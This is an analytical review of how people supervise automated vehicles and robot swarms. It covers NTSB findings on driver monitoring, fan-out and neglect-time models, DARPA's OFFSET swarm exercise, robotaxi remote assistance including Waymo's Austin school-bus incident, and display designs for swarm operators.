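Even drivers who are paid to watch the road can look away. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

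In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's supervision of its drivers. A camera in the car recorded whether the driver was watching the road, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Such a recording can help prevent a crash only if a person or a machine responds to it in time. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

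### The responses

Skores's *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* reports that after the NTSB's hearing on the two BlueCruise crashes, a Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's statement doesn't really answer the NTSB's criticism, which was about the design. Ford had set the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds.

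In its April 2026 letters, the NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away short. It recommended that NHTSA require the same three features in all new cars with partial automation. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter limits on speeding. The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, but it can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

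In 2020, after the Mountain View investigation, the NTSB had asked for US performance standards for driver monitoring. It wanted NHTSA to develop them with SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation. According to the NTSB, SAE showed no interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented early results in November 2025, but had not issued a standard when the NTSB completed its report.

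The NTSB describes the EU requirement as covering both manual driving and partial automation, but it may do less for partial automation than that suggests. The European Commission's rules let a car turn off the required warning automatically while partial automation is on, if the automation has "appropriate" monitoring of its own. Drivers can also turn the warning off themselves until they next start the car. The EU's approach may still spread, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) lists a proposal for a UN regulation based on it.

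### Does monitoring make driving safer?

Alerts clearly make drivers respond to the monitor. In both BlueCruise crashes, the driver had received an alert for looking away in the half-minute before the crash, and in Philadelphia the system recorded the driver's eyes back on the road three seconds later. It is much less certain that alerts make people watch the road better for the next several miles. The NTSB cites a 2025 naturalistic study in which drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at highway speed. Drivers who needed reminding that often had not changed their habits much, though they might have been worse without the reminders.

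Two US organizations that rate partial automation, Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, rated BlueCruise favorably compared with its competitors. Tests for such ratings can show whether a system detects a turned head or a phone in the hand and how soon it warns the driver, but they can't measure how well owners watch the road after months of use.

The NTSB's case for stricter monitoring is based on crash investigations and studies of glances, not on a comparison of crash rates between cars with better and worse monitoring. The case is reasonable, because a driver who hasn't looked at the road can't respond to what is on it. But we can't estimate from this evidence how many crashes a two-second reset, for example, would prevent. A manufacturer could learn more by randomly assigning different reset rules to cars of the same model and comparing how their drivers look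 at the road and how often they brake hard.

US crash reports can't currently provide that comparison. Manufacturers have to report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had submitted 35. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to how the companies learn of crashes. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmit automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

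## How many robots one person can keep track of

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver looked away from the road for four of the last five seconds before the crash. An operator who divides attention equally among five robots must also look away from each one four-fifths of the time. With a group of robots, the important questions are how long each robot can go without attention and whether the operator notices when one needs it.

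### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise while keeping their performance acceptable. The usual estimate depends on two quantities defined in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007). Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to work out the robot's situation, decide what it should do and give the command.

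Suppose an operator gives one robot a command and turns away. The robot will run acceptably for a time NT. In that time the operator can help NT/IT other robots, one after another, before the first needs attention again. Counting the first robot as well gives

FO = NT/IT + 1

If a robot can run alone for 240 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of help, the operator can help six others before returning to it, and so can handle seven robots in all.

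That operator has no idle time, because seven robots at 40 seconds each take up the whole 280-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Within that limit, the operator could handle just under five robots instead of seven.

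### Robots that wait for help

The formula also assumes that each robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell pointed out two reasons why it might not. The operator may be busy with another robot, so this one waits in a queue (WTQ). Or the operator may not have noticed that the robot needs help, a delay they attribute to lost situation awareness (WTSA). They added both waits to the interaction time:

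FO = NT/(IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

Suppose that each time a robot needs help, it spends 8 seconds in the queue and 32 seconds unnoticed.

| Waiting included | IT plus waiting | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 7 robots |
| Queueing only | 48 s | 6 robots |
| Unnoticed need only | 72 s | 4.3 robots |
| Both | 80 s | 4 robots |

With these numbers, a display that immediately showed which robot needed help would raise the capacity from four to six, while eliminating the queue would barely change it. More capable robots that doubled neglect time to 480 seconds would bring the capacity back up to seven if nothing else changed. But operators tend to check reliable machines less often. If the time a robot's need for help went unnoticed rose from 32 to 112 seconds as a result, the capacity would still be four.

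The correction is rougher than the original formula. While one robot waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time, so adding the queueing time counts some of the operator's time twice. Waits also depend on the size of the group, so we can't use waits measured with four robots to predict how long each of seven would wait. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction. It is probably most useful for comparing how much each kind of delay reduces the number of robots one person can supervise.

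### Twelve operators with four aircraft each

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four unmanned aircraft that flew to targets and attacked them. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operator had to change routes when threats appeared and make sure each aircraft reached its targets on time. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

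Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for rescheduling. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits while the operator was dealing with the aircraft and 35 seconds for waits in the queue. It made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included all these waits, the estimated capacity in the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the software.

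The 36% fall occurred with the most automated version. Its operators handled weapons only by exception but still had to replan routes. Their aircraft sat unnoticed part of the time. The operators who got rescheduling suggestions struggled most, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed aircraft that needed attention.

With only three people per version, the differences between versions are weak evidence. Overall, the version did not significantly affect unnoticed need, but the amount of replanning clearly did. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so events came closer together.

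The measure of awareness is also indirect. The researchers recorded unnoticed need whenever an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing. This would have included times when the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it, and might have missed times when the operator was busy with one aircraft and unaware of trouble with another. The researchers could have measured awareness more directly by pausing the simulation and asking the operator which aircraft needed help.

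Cummings and Mitchell could not separately measure how long operators took to understand an aircraft's situation after switching from another, because mouse clicks showed only when someone selected an aircraft. Researchers who time how quickly drivers take over from automated cars face the same difficulty.

### When the formula stops working

Both versions of the formula assume that the robots are identical and work on independent tasks. In the earlier example, three of the twelve search drones lost their radio link behind the same ridge, so two had to wait while the operator dealt with the other. If drones failed independently, the operator would usually get such problems one at a time. The average neglect time could be the same in both cases, but the queue would be much longer when drones fail together.

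When robots share a task, what one robot does also affects when the others need attention. If one drone finds the missing hiker, the operator has to redirect the other eleven, even if each has just received a command. Crandall and Cummings, who studied only independent tasks, note that such links can affect every measurement of the team. They also distinguish awareness of a single robot from awareness of the whole team. An operator could know the position and battery level of every drone and still not realize that no drone is searching the valley.

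When a group mixes types of robots, each type has its own neglect and interaction times, so a single ratio no longer describes the group. The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on the task. Cummings and Mitchell report that in earlier simulations, one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the machines were. There is no general limit on how many robots a person can supervise, and a number from one system is a poor guide to another.

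The formula fits swarms least well. Robots in a swarm are designed to respond to one another, and some swarms improve when left alone for a while, so neglect time has no simple meaning for them. Operators also command groups rather than individual robots, which lets one person direct far more than a dozen robots.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in a program called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). The last field exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One team's commanders took turns directing small drones and ground robots through a mock town to find and secure a target while simulated enemies disabled many of the vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

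The commander, who wore a virtual-reality headset, mostly dealt with groups of vehicles. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan made up of tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles for each tactic. The vehicles then planned their own routes, and the drones flew back by themselves when they finished. On November 16, the team planned to launch all 91 of its real vehicles with eight tactics, so at the start the commander had closer to 8 things to follow than 91.

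The total of over 100 vehicles includes simulated ones. On the main days of the exercise, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles. The vehicles were not all moving at once. In the first 35 minutes on November 16, 74 different real vehicles set out, many of them more than once.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software combined these into an estimate of overall workload. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

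The estimates are approximate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of a different task. One of the two commanders considered visual demands the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed for much of the exercise, and the researchers substituted typical values. Stress seems to have inflated some estimates. On November 16, when important visitors were watching, one commander's heart rate and breathing suggested heavy physical work that the commander wasn't doing.

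Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. The exercise shows that two experts could, most of the time, direct a swarm of this size without being overloaded. A newly trained soldier might find it much harder.

### Why low workload doesn't mean good awareness

Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not what the commanders knew about the swarm. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. It can be moderate because the person is following everything easily or has stopped trying to follow most of it. In Parasuraman and colleagues' cockpit experiment, the complacent group did its other tasks as well as the other participants did, but missed many of the automation's failures. A workload monitor on the bridge of the Royal Majesty would probably have shown nothing unusual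 for most of the 33 hours.

Completing the mission doesn't show that the commander knew the vehicles' state either. A commander with dozens of vehicles to spare could lose track of ten and still secure the target. The OFFSET vehicles also handled some problems themselves. They tried to clear their own traffic jams, and vehicles disabled by simulated enemies went to a medic or back to base on their own.

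Keeping track seems to have been the hard part. The commander's estimated workload on November 16 peaked at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked over the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their work or been disabled. During the longest unbroken overload that day, which lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. These are questions about perception and comprehension, and the commander evidently had to work to answer them.

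Testing the commanders' awareness directly would have taken little extra effort. An experimenter was already asking them to rate their workload about every ten minutes, and could also have asked how many vehicles were still active and checked the answer against the vehicles' own reports. On the first day of data collection, rain forced the team into a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles, so the experimenter could have frozen the mission and used SAGAT.

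### When the swarm changes size

The number of vehicles a supervisor has to follow also changes as a swarm loses some and gains replacements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes in two online studies with 34 people. Each person watched a series of seven-second clips in which a flock of drones in four colors crossed the screen and one vanished partway. After each clip, they named the missing drone's color and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones changed between clips, by two at a time in the first study and by 4 to 16 in the second.

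Hunt and colleagues compared workload ratings for each clip with ratings for clips that showed a swarm of the same size but followed no change in size. After a small increase, people generally rated their workload the same or lower, as if they had eased into the larger swarm. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, an effect the researchers call workload residue. These differences disappeared when the swarm grew or shrank by eight or more robots. The researchers suspect that a large change makes people start afresh.

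A simpler explanation for the small-change results is that people who have just answered 4 may tend to answer 4 again when the next clip looks much the same. That would produce lower ratings after an increase and higher ones after a decrease, even if the mental effort of the previous clip had no lasting effect. The effects were also modest, and Hunt and colleagues do not report significance tests for them.

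Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after increases of eight or more robots and better after decreases of that size. In both cases, they rated their workload about the same as for an unchanged swarm, which is another reason not to use workload as a stand-in for awareness.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually and removing them in larger batches. Operators can easily follow this advice when they control the timing, but not when drones are lost to an enemy or a failing battery. The experiment tested only whether people could spot a missing drone, which software can usually do for them. It is an open question whether the size of a change also affects harder work, such as deciding what the remaining drones should do.

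### Advising driverless taxis

Driverless taxis (Level 4) must be able to stop safely by themselves, but their operators still employ people to advise cars in ambiguous situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent.

The Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen reports in *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and that another Chinese company, Pony AI, had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had only three.

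Other companies have disclosed less. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no ratio of operators to vehicles in its reply. None of the seven would tell him how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo's ratio of 43 is not a fan-out, because its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicles, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Agents leave a common pool to answer a request and return to it afterward, usually within seconds. At any moment, some of the 3,000 cars must be parked or charging, and some of the agents are checking whether a car is clean or talking to the police after a collision. The companies' ratios may also not be comparable. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes WeRide's system as teleoperation, in which a person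 drives the car remotely.

Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the company reports more than 400,000 rides a week. If the agents spent all their time answering cars, they could average at most about 106 seconds per ride. If they were busy at most 70% of the time, the limit would be about 74 seconds. The actual average could be far lower, but we can't tell without the number of requests.

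### Learning a car's situation from nothing

An agent who takes a request has not been following the trip and has only seconds to get a feel for the situation, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to do so. The companies deal with this mainly by reducing what the agent has to know.

According to Motional's reply to Markey, when one of its cars meets something ambiguous, such as unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops safely and contacts the assistance center. It sends information about the situation, along with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the maneuver only if it looks safe.

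At Waymo, software matches each request with an agent certified to handle that kind of problem. The agent sees camera views and other sensor data, according to Changing Lanes. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes a Waymo statement that its cars often send multiple-choice questions to get context. The car keeps driving or waiting in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers.

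Stopping the car first gives the remote agent more time than a driver who has seven seconds to take over. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph. A stopped car may block traffic, however, while the agent studies its camera feeds.

A car that requests help nearly eliminates one of the delays in Cummings and Mitchell's formula, the time robots spend waiting because nobody has noticed them. Agents also avoid the vigilance decrement because they don't have to keep watch over 43 cars. But this works only for problems that the car detects. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, the failure is silent, because the car sends no request and the agents have no reason to look.

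### A wrong answer in Austin

An agent who gets a request can still misunderstand the scene. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was the correct response. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

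An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. It did not hit anyone. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's mistake. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by then, three of them before the car sent its question, which may have suggested to the agent that the signals were off. That is a guess, since the NTSB has not said what the agent could see.

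Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or received outdated images over a slow connection. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the license concern applies mainly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who need only a local license. Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its US centers is 150 milliseconds, which is too short to matter much when the bus was standing still with its signals on.

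The office's criticism of the industry's main safeguard is stronger. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can plausibly do that when an agent suggests a path and the car's own sensors detect a cyclist in it. But the Austin car asked about the signals because it was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard is therefore weakest when the car needs a person to supply a fact. When a wrong "no" could kill a child, as it could here, a company could require two agents to agree before the car moves, though this would take more staff and make cars wait longer.

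Waits would be longest when many cars need help at once. The pool works well if requests arrive independently, which fan-out also assumes, but a power cut that darkened a city's traffic lights could cause many requests at the same time. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's 3,000 cars sent a request at the same moment and each request took 20 seconds of an agent's time. Even if all 70 agents were free and qualified to answer, the last cars would wait about 80 seconds before anyone looked at them. Agents rushing through the queue would also have less time to understand each scene.

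People also disagree about what the agents are responsible for knowing. The companies maintain that the car does all the driving and the agent only gives advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that supplying a single necessary input can make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car asking for help could be regarded as dropping to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. If so, the agent would briefly take on a Level 2 driver's duty to watch the road, despite having joined the trip seconds earlier and seeing only what the car's sensors show.

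## How to show an operator the state of a swarm

While a remote agent who helps a driverless taxi has to understand one car and the street around it, a swarm's operator has to understand things that no single robot's camera can show, such as whether the group is holding together, where it is heading, and whether it has finished switching behaviors.

### Why a swarm is hard to read

An operator can check robots one at a time when each has its own job. If a drone with orders to search the north of a valley is flying south, something is probably wrong. In a swarm, each robot follows local rules, such as staying close to its nearest neighbors and matching their direction. A robot that suddenly turns around may have a fault or may be correctly following neighbors that have also turned, so the operator has to look at the neighbors to find out which.

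People also have little everyday experience of robot swarms, as Walker (2017) notes in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, but some evidence on how they cope is encouraging. In *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) found that people were good at recognizing a swarm gathering at a point, flocking or dispersing amid background noise, and that gathering was the easiest to recognize. A survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, describes another experiment, in which people chose between two behaviors to make a swarm cover as much ground as possible. Their share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80% over 50 trials.

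Operators in the field rarely get such a clear view. In DARPA's OFFSET exercises, one team's vehicles lost contact when they had no line of sight to a base station. When a robot stops reporting, its operator may not know whether it has crashed or is just behind a wall. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that neighboring vehicles on that team also could not exchange messages unless both were connected to the network's access point, which made collisions more likely. Their own team's vehicles could communicate directly, and one person commanded 174 of them.

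An operator also can't always tell from a single snapshot whether a flock is healthy. Just after a flock gets an order to turn, its robots may point in many directions, much as they may when a flock is breaking up. In a healthy flock, the headings will soon converge.

### How effort grows with the number of robots

Kolling and colleagues describe the operator's effort with a notation from computer science, in which n is the number of robots.

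| Growth in effort | Example | If the number of robots doubles |
|---|---|---|
| O(1), constant | The operator marks an area and the robots divide it among themselves | Same effort |
| O(n), proportional | Robots search separate areas and need help one at a time | Twice the effort |
| O(>n), faster than proportional | The operator steers each of several robots pushing one box | More than twice the effort |

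Fan-out is a special case of O(n). Swarms are attractive because the operator's effort could stay constant, or O(1), as robots are added, but operators often have to split a swarm into groups. If k groups work independently, the effort is O(k), and fan-out applies to groups instead of robots. If the groups interfere with each other, the effort grows faster because any pair of groups might conflict, and eight groups form 28 pairs.

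This notation describes commanding a swarm better than it describes monitoring one. An operator can send a hundred robots across a town with one gesture, but may have to check all hundred to find the nine that went down the wrong street, unless the display highlights them.

The type of command also affects what the operator needs to see. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 people guide simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots on a foraging task. The operators either selected a group and gave it a new behavior, or placed a virtual beacon that changed the behavior of any robot nearby. Operators need to know where robots are to select them, but can use a beacon without that information. Selection generally performed better and scaled better to large swarms, so sending position data may be worthwhile where bandwidth allows. Simple autonomous swarms outperformed the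 human operators in open areas, but people adapted better to obstacles.

### When waiting helps

A swarm's performance may improve without attention, contrary to the assumption behind fan-out that a robot's performance gets worse. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, call this effect neglect benevolence. Leaving the swarm alone for a while after a command can let its behavior stabilize, and a new command that comes too soon can do harm.

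Their simulated robots illustrate the mechanism. The operator broadcasts a heading, but each robot has a random error in its sense of direction, so the robots set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbors' headings. For illustration, suppose three robots are in a row, so that the middle one has two neighbors and the others have one each. Their errors relative to the commanded heading would change like this:

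| Time after the command | Left robot | Middle robot | Right robot | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −40° | −10° | +50° | 90° |
| 2 s | −25° | 0° | +20° | 45° |
| 4 s | −12.5° | −1.7° | +10° | 22.5° |
| 6 s | −7.1° | −1.4° | +4.2° | 11.3° |

The disagreement halves every two seconds. If the operator sends a new heading at 2 seconds, new errors replace the partly settled ones and convergence starts again. An operator who keeps correcting a swarm because it looks disorganized can therefore prevent it from settling. To know how long to wait, the operator needs to know how far the swarm has converged.

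### Steering with a 20-second delay

Walker and colleagues tested waiting and forecasting with 21 people. Each person guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-meter square containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm would find few. Operators could stop the robots, send a heading, or turn on rules that pulled distant neighbors together and pushed close ones apart.

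Each person did one mission without delay, one with a 10-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay and a forecast. In the delayed missions, the positions on the screen were 10 seconds old and a command took another 10 seconds to arrive. Robots moving at 0.5 meters per second would travel 10 meters in those 20 seconds, more than twice the 4-meter range of their target sensors. The forecast showed a pale shadow of each robot where it would be when a new command reached it, assuming it kept going straight.

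| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of target-rich areas (m²/s) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

(Connectivity here is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records which robots are linked. It is zero if the swarm has split and rises as the links between robots get denser.)

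The delay significantly reduced targets and coverage. With the forecast, neither differed significantly from the mission without delay, and the researchers concluded that the display had removed the delay's effect. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 21 people. On average, the forecast recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage, still a substantial benefit from a simple calculation.

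The evidence for neglect benevolence is more indirect. Operators whose signals were delayed sent fewer commands, and their swarms stayed better connected, as the idea predicts. But they didn't find more targets, because the delay also made steering harder. A better test would make operators wait for different lengths of time between commands without delaying the signals.

Operators also differed in how they used the rules that held the swarm together. Those who applied them after most heading commands covered more ground but strayed further from the intended direction. Neither approach led to significantly more targets. According to Kolling and colleagues' survey, a companion paper showed that people who issued frequent commands performed worse. However, the abstract of that paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues,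 2012), reports two different but equally successful strategies, so the effect of frequent commands may depend on the task.

In a later experiment described in the survey, people watched a swarm move into one formation and chose when to order it into another, trying to complete the second formation as early as possible. The best moment to give the order was not always the earliest. People learned to approximate it, and a display that used information from the control algorithm seemed to help. Researchers have also proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of mathematically simple (linear, time-invariant) systems and have found an algorithm that calculates the best moment for a command. Where designers have a good model of the swarm, a display could tell the operator how long to wait.

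### Every robot or a summary

Displaying every robot uses the most bandwidth and, in a large swarm, may overwhelm the operator with detail. The survey describes a foraging experiment in which operators received the position of one robot at a time, the swarm's average position and direction, or the position of every robot. They performed about equally well with the averages as with every robot's position.

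A summary can also be enough to predict what a swarm will do. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, tested projection and not just task performance. They showed people swarms performing one of three behaviors and asked them to predict the swarm's future state. People who saw only the swarm's center and an ellipse around it predicted as accurately as people who saw every robot. Two displays that showed only a few "leader" robots led to worse predictions.

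Calculating a swarm's center for the operator may also correct a common error. According to *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, people who judge the center of a stationary group by eye tend to place it too far in the direction the group seems to be heading.

However, an average hides exceptions. If a swarm splits to pass a building, its average position may be inside the building, and an ellipse around both halves may look like one loose group. Each type of display leaves something out:

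| Display | Most useful for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot | Finding strays, stopped robots and splits | The overall pattern, if there are many robots |
| Center and ellipse | Following and predicting the movement of a cohesive swarm | Splits, strays and individual failures |
| Groups by task | Checking which jobs have robots working on them | Robots that have a job but aren't making progress |
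| Forecast | Compensating for delay | Changes that the forecasting model leaves out |

The straight-line forecast in the delay experiment would have been least accurate just after a command took effect, while the robots were still agreeing on a direction. That is also when an operator most needs to know whether to wait. A forecast that included the averaging rule might have helped more.

### The OFFSET sand table

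The OFFSET commander used several of these displays together. Adams and colleagues describe a virtual "sand table", a three-dimensional model of the mock town that the commander could enlarge and view from any side. An overhead map would not have shown how high each drone was flying or the sides of buildings, where drones had to look for information.

Vehicles carrying out the same tactic appeared in the same shade, and the commander could manage them as a group. Pointing at a tactic highlighted its vehicles, and pointing at a vehicle brought up a symbol with its type, equipment, battery level, current task and planned route. The symbol also showed whether the vehicle's reports were up to date, which helps distinguish a stopped vehicle from one that has only lost contact. Vehicles disabled by simulated enemies looked different from the rest.

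Sounds marked important events, such as the discovery of a hazard or the loss of a vehicle, and a synthetic voice announced when a tactic failed. These alerts seem sensible for an operator who is looking at another part of the town. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment with 16 people in which operators responded faster to feedback about a swarm when the feedback combined sight, sound and touch.

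A panel on the commander's left listed the tactics in progress, and one on the right listed hazards and whether the swarm had dealt with them. Another display, always in view, showed how many vehicles of each type were available. The commander could hide whole classes of objects because there was too much to show at once.

During the longest overload, part of the commander's work was counting the drones that needed new batteries, and the interface showed battery levels on the symbols of individual vehicles. A running total of drones low on power might have saved much of that effort, because the commander needed a fact about the whole swarm. Adams and colleagues didn't compare the interface with another one, so it is unclear which of its features helped.

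### Seeing through one robot at a time

In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016) gave the operator almost none of this information. They placed 25 simulated robots in a 4-by-3-meter arena. The robots gathered into clusters by themselves, but two walls blocked their view and kept the clusters apart. The operator had ten minutes to bring all the robots together.

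Operators could connect to only one robot at a time, which the system chose at random. They could request a small picture from its camera or read its other sensors, but not both at once. They could also drive the robot and change the behavior of the robots connected to it. They had to stop a cluster before they could count the robots in it.

| Operator | People | View | Share of robots in the largest cluster |
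|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42% |
| Untrained | 16 | Whole arena from above | 90% |
| Untrained, third trial, after one trial with the overhead view | 16 | One robot | 59% |
| Untrained, third trial, never given the overhead view | 19 | One robot | 51% |
| An hour of training | 3 | One robot | 57–69% |
| Developers of the system | 3 | One robot | 76–99% |

Without the overhead view, untrained people did no better than a program that issued random commands in the same proportions. Having used the overhead view once didn't help them significantly in later trials. The developers waited 43 seconds on average before acting, while untrained people with the restricted view waited about 3 to 6 seconds. The longer wait gave the robots time to form small clusters, which were easier to lead than scattered individuals. The developers also spent more of their time reading sensors and less driving.

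The researchers concluded that lack of awareness was the main difficulty. Untrained people succeeded with the same controls once they could see the whole arena from overhead, which supports that conclusion. But the researchers measured performance and actions, and inferred awareness from them. An overhead view also makes it easier to plan a route and steer along it. There were only three developers, and they may have succeeded partly because they already knew how the robots' rules worked.

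The robots formed separate clusters in this task, so the number of clusters and their rough positions would be a better summary than a center and ellipse, which would probably not have helped much.

### Leaving the positioning to a robot sheepdog

Software that can estimate a swarm's shape can act on the estimate as well as inform the operator. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, studied groups that accept no commands, such as flocks of birds. In virtual reality, 24 people used a simulated sheepdog to drive 25 agents into a pen within 90 seconds. They either steered the dog with a joystick or told it to circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward or stop.

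When driving the flock, the dog headed for the point

P = C − (R + d)û

where C is the flock's center, û is the direction from there to the pen, R is the distance from the center to the farthest corner of the flock's boundary, and d is a safety margin. The dog therefore stayed behind the flock even as its shape changed, and the operator didn't have to work out where that was.

Participants herded an average of 20 agents into the pen with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the commands, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale. But 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and most suggested combining the two. One participant felt more relaxed when using the commands. The researchers did not measure awareness, so it is unclear whether this participant had more attention for the flock or was giving it less.

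The dog's calculation had the same weakness as a summary display. Yadav and colleagues found that a single stray could distort the center, which they calculated by averaging the corners of the boundary. Suppose the boundary has eight corners, seven around the flock and one at a stray 48 meters away. The center moves about 6 meters toward the stray, and R becomes about 42 meters, so the dog may go too far away to influence the flock. The researchers solved this by ignoring groups of fewer than three agents. An operator who saw only the corrected summary would not know the strays existed.

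### A language model that plans for the swarm

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software also does much of the planning. The system expresses the mission's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "rescue casualties before fighting major fires". It uses these rules to work out which sequences of tasks are allowed. A language model then breaks each task into steps, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. The operator confirms or changes plans at particular points and can follow progress on a diagram of the allowed sequences.

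Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, planned both manually and with the system. With the system, interventions fell from an average of 3.49 to 0.79, and non-experts' planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds. The abstract reports a 49% drop in physiological stress, but according to the body of the paper, that figure comes from a workload questionnaire and stress fell by 11.2%.

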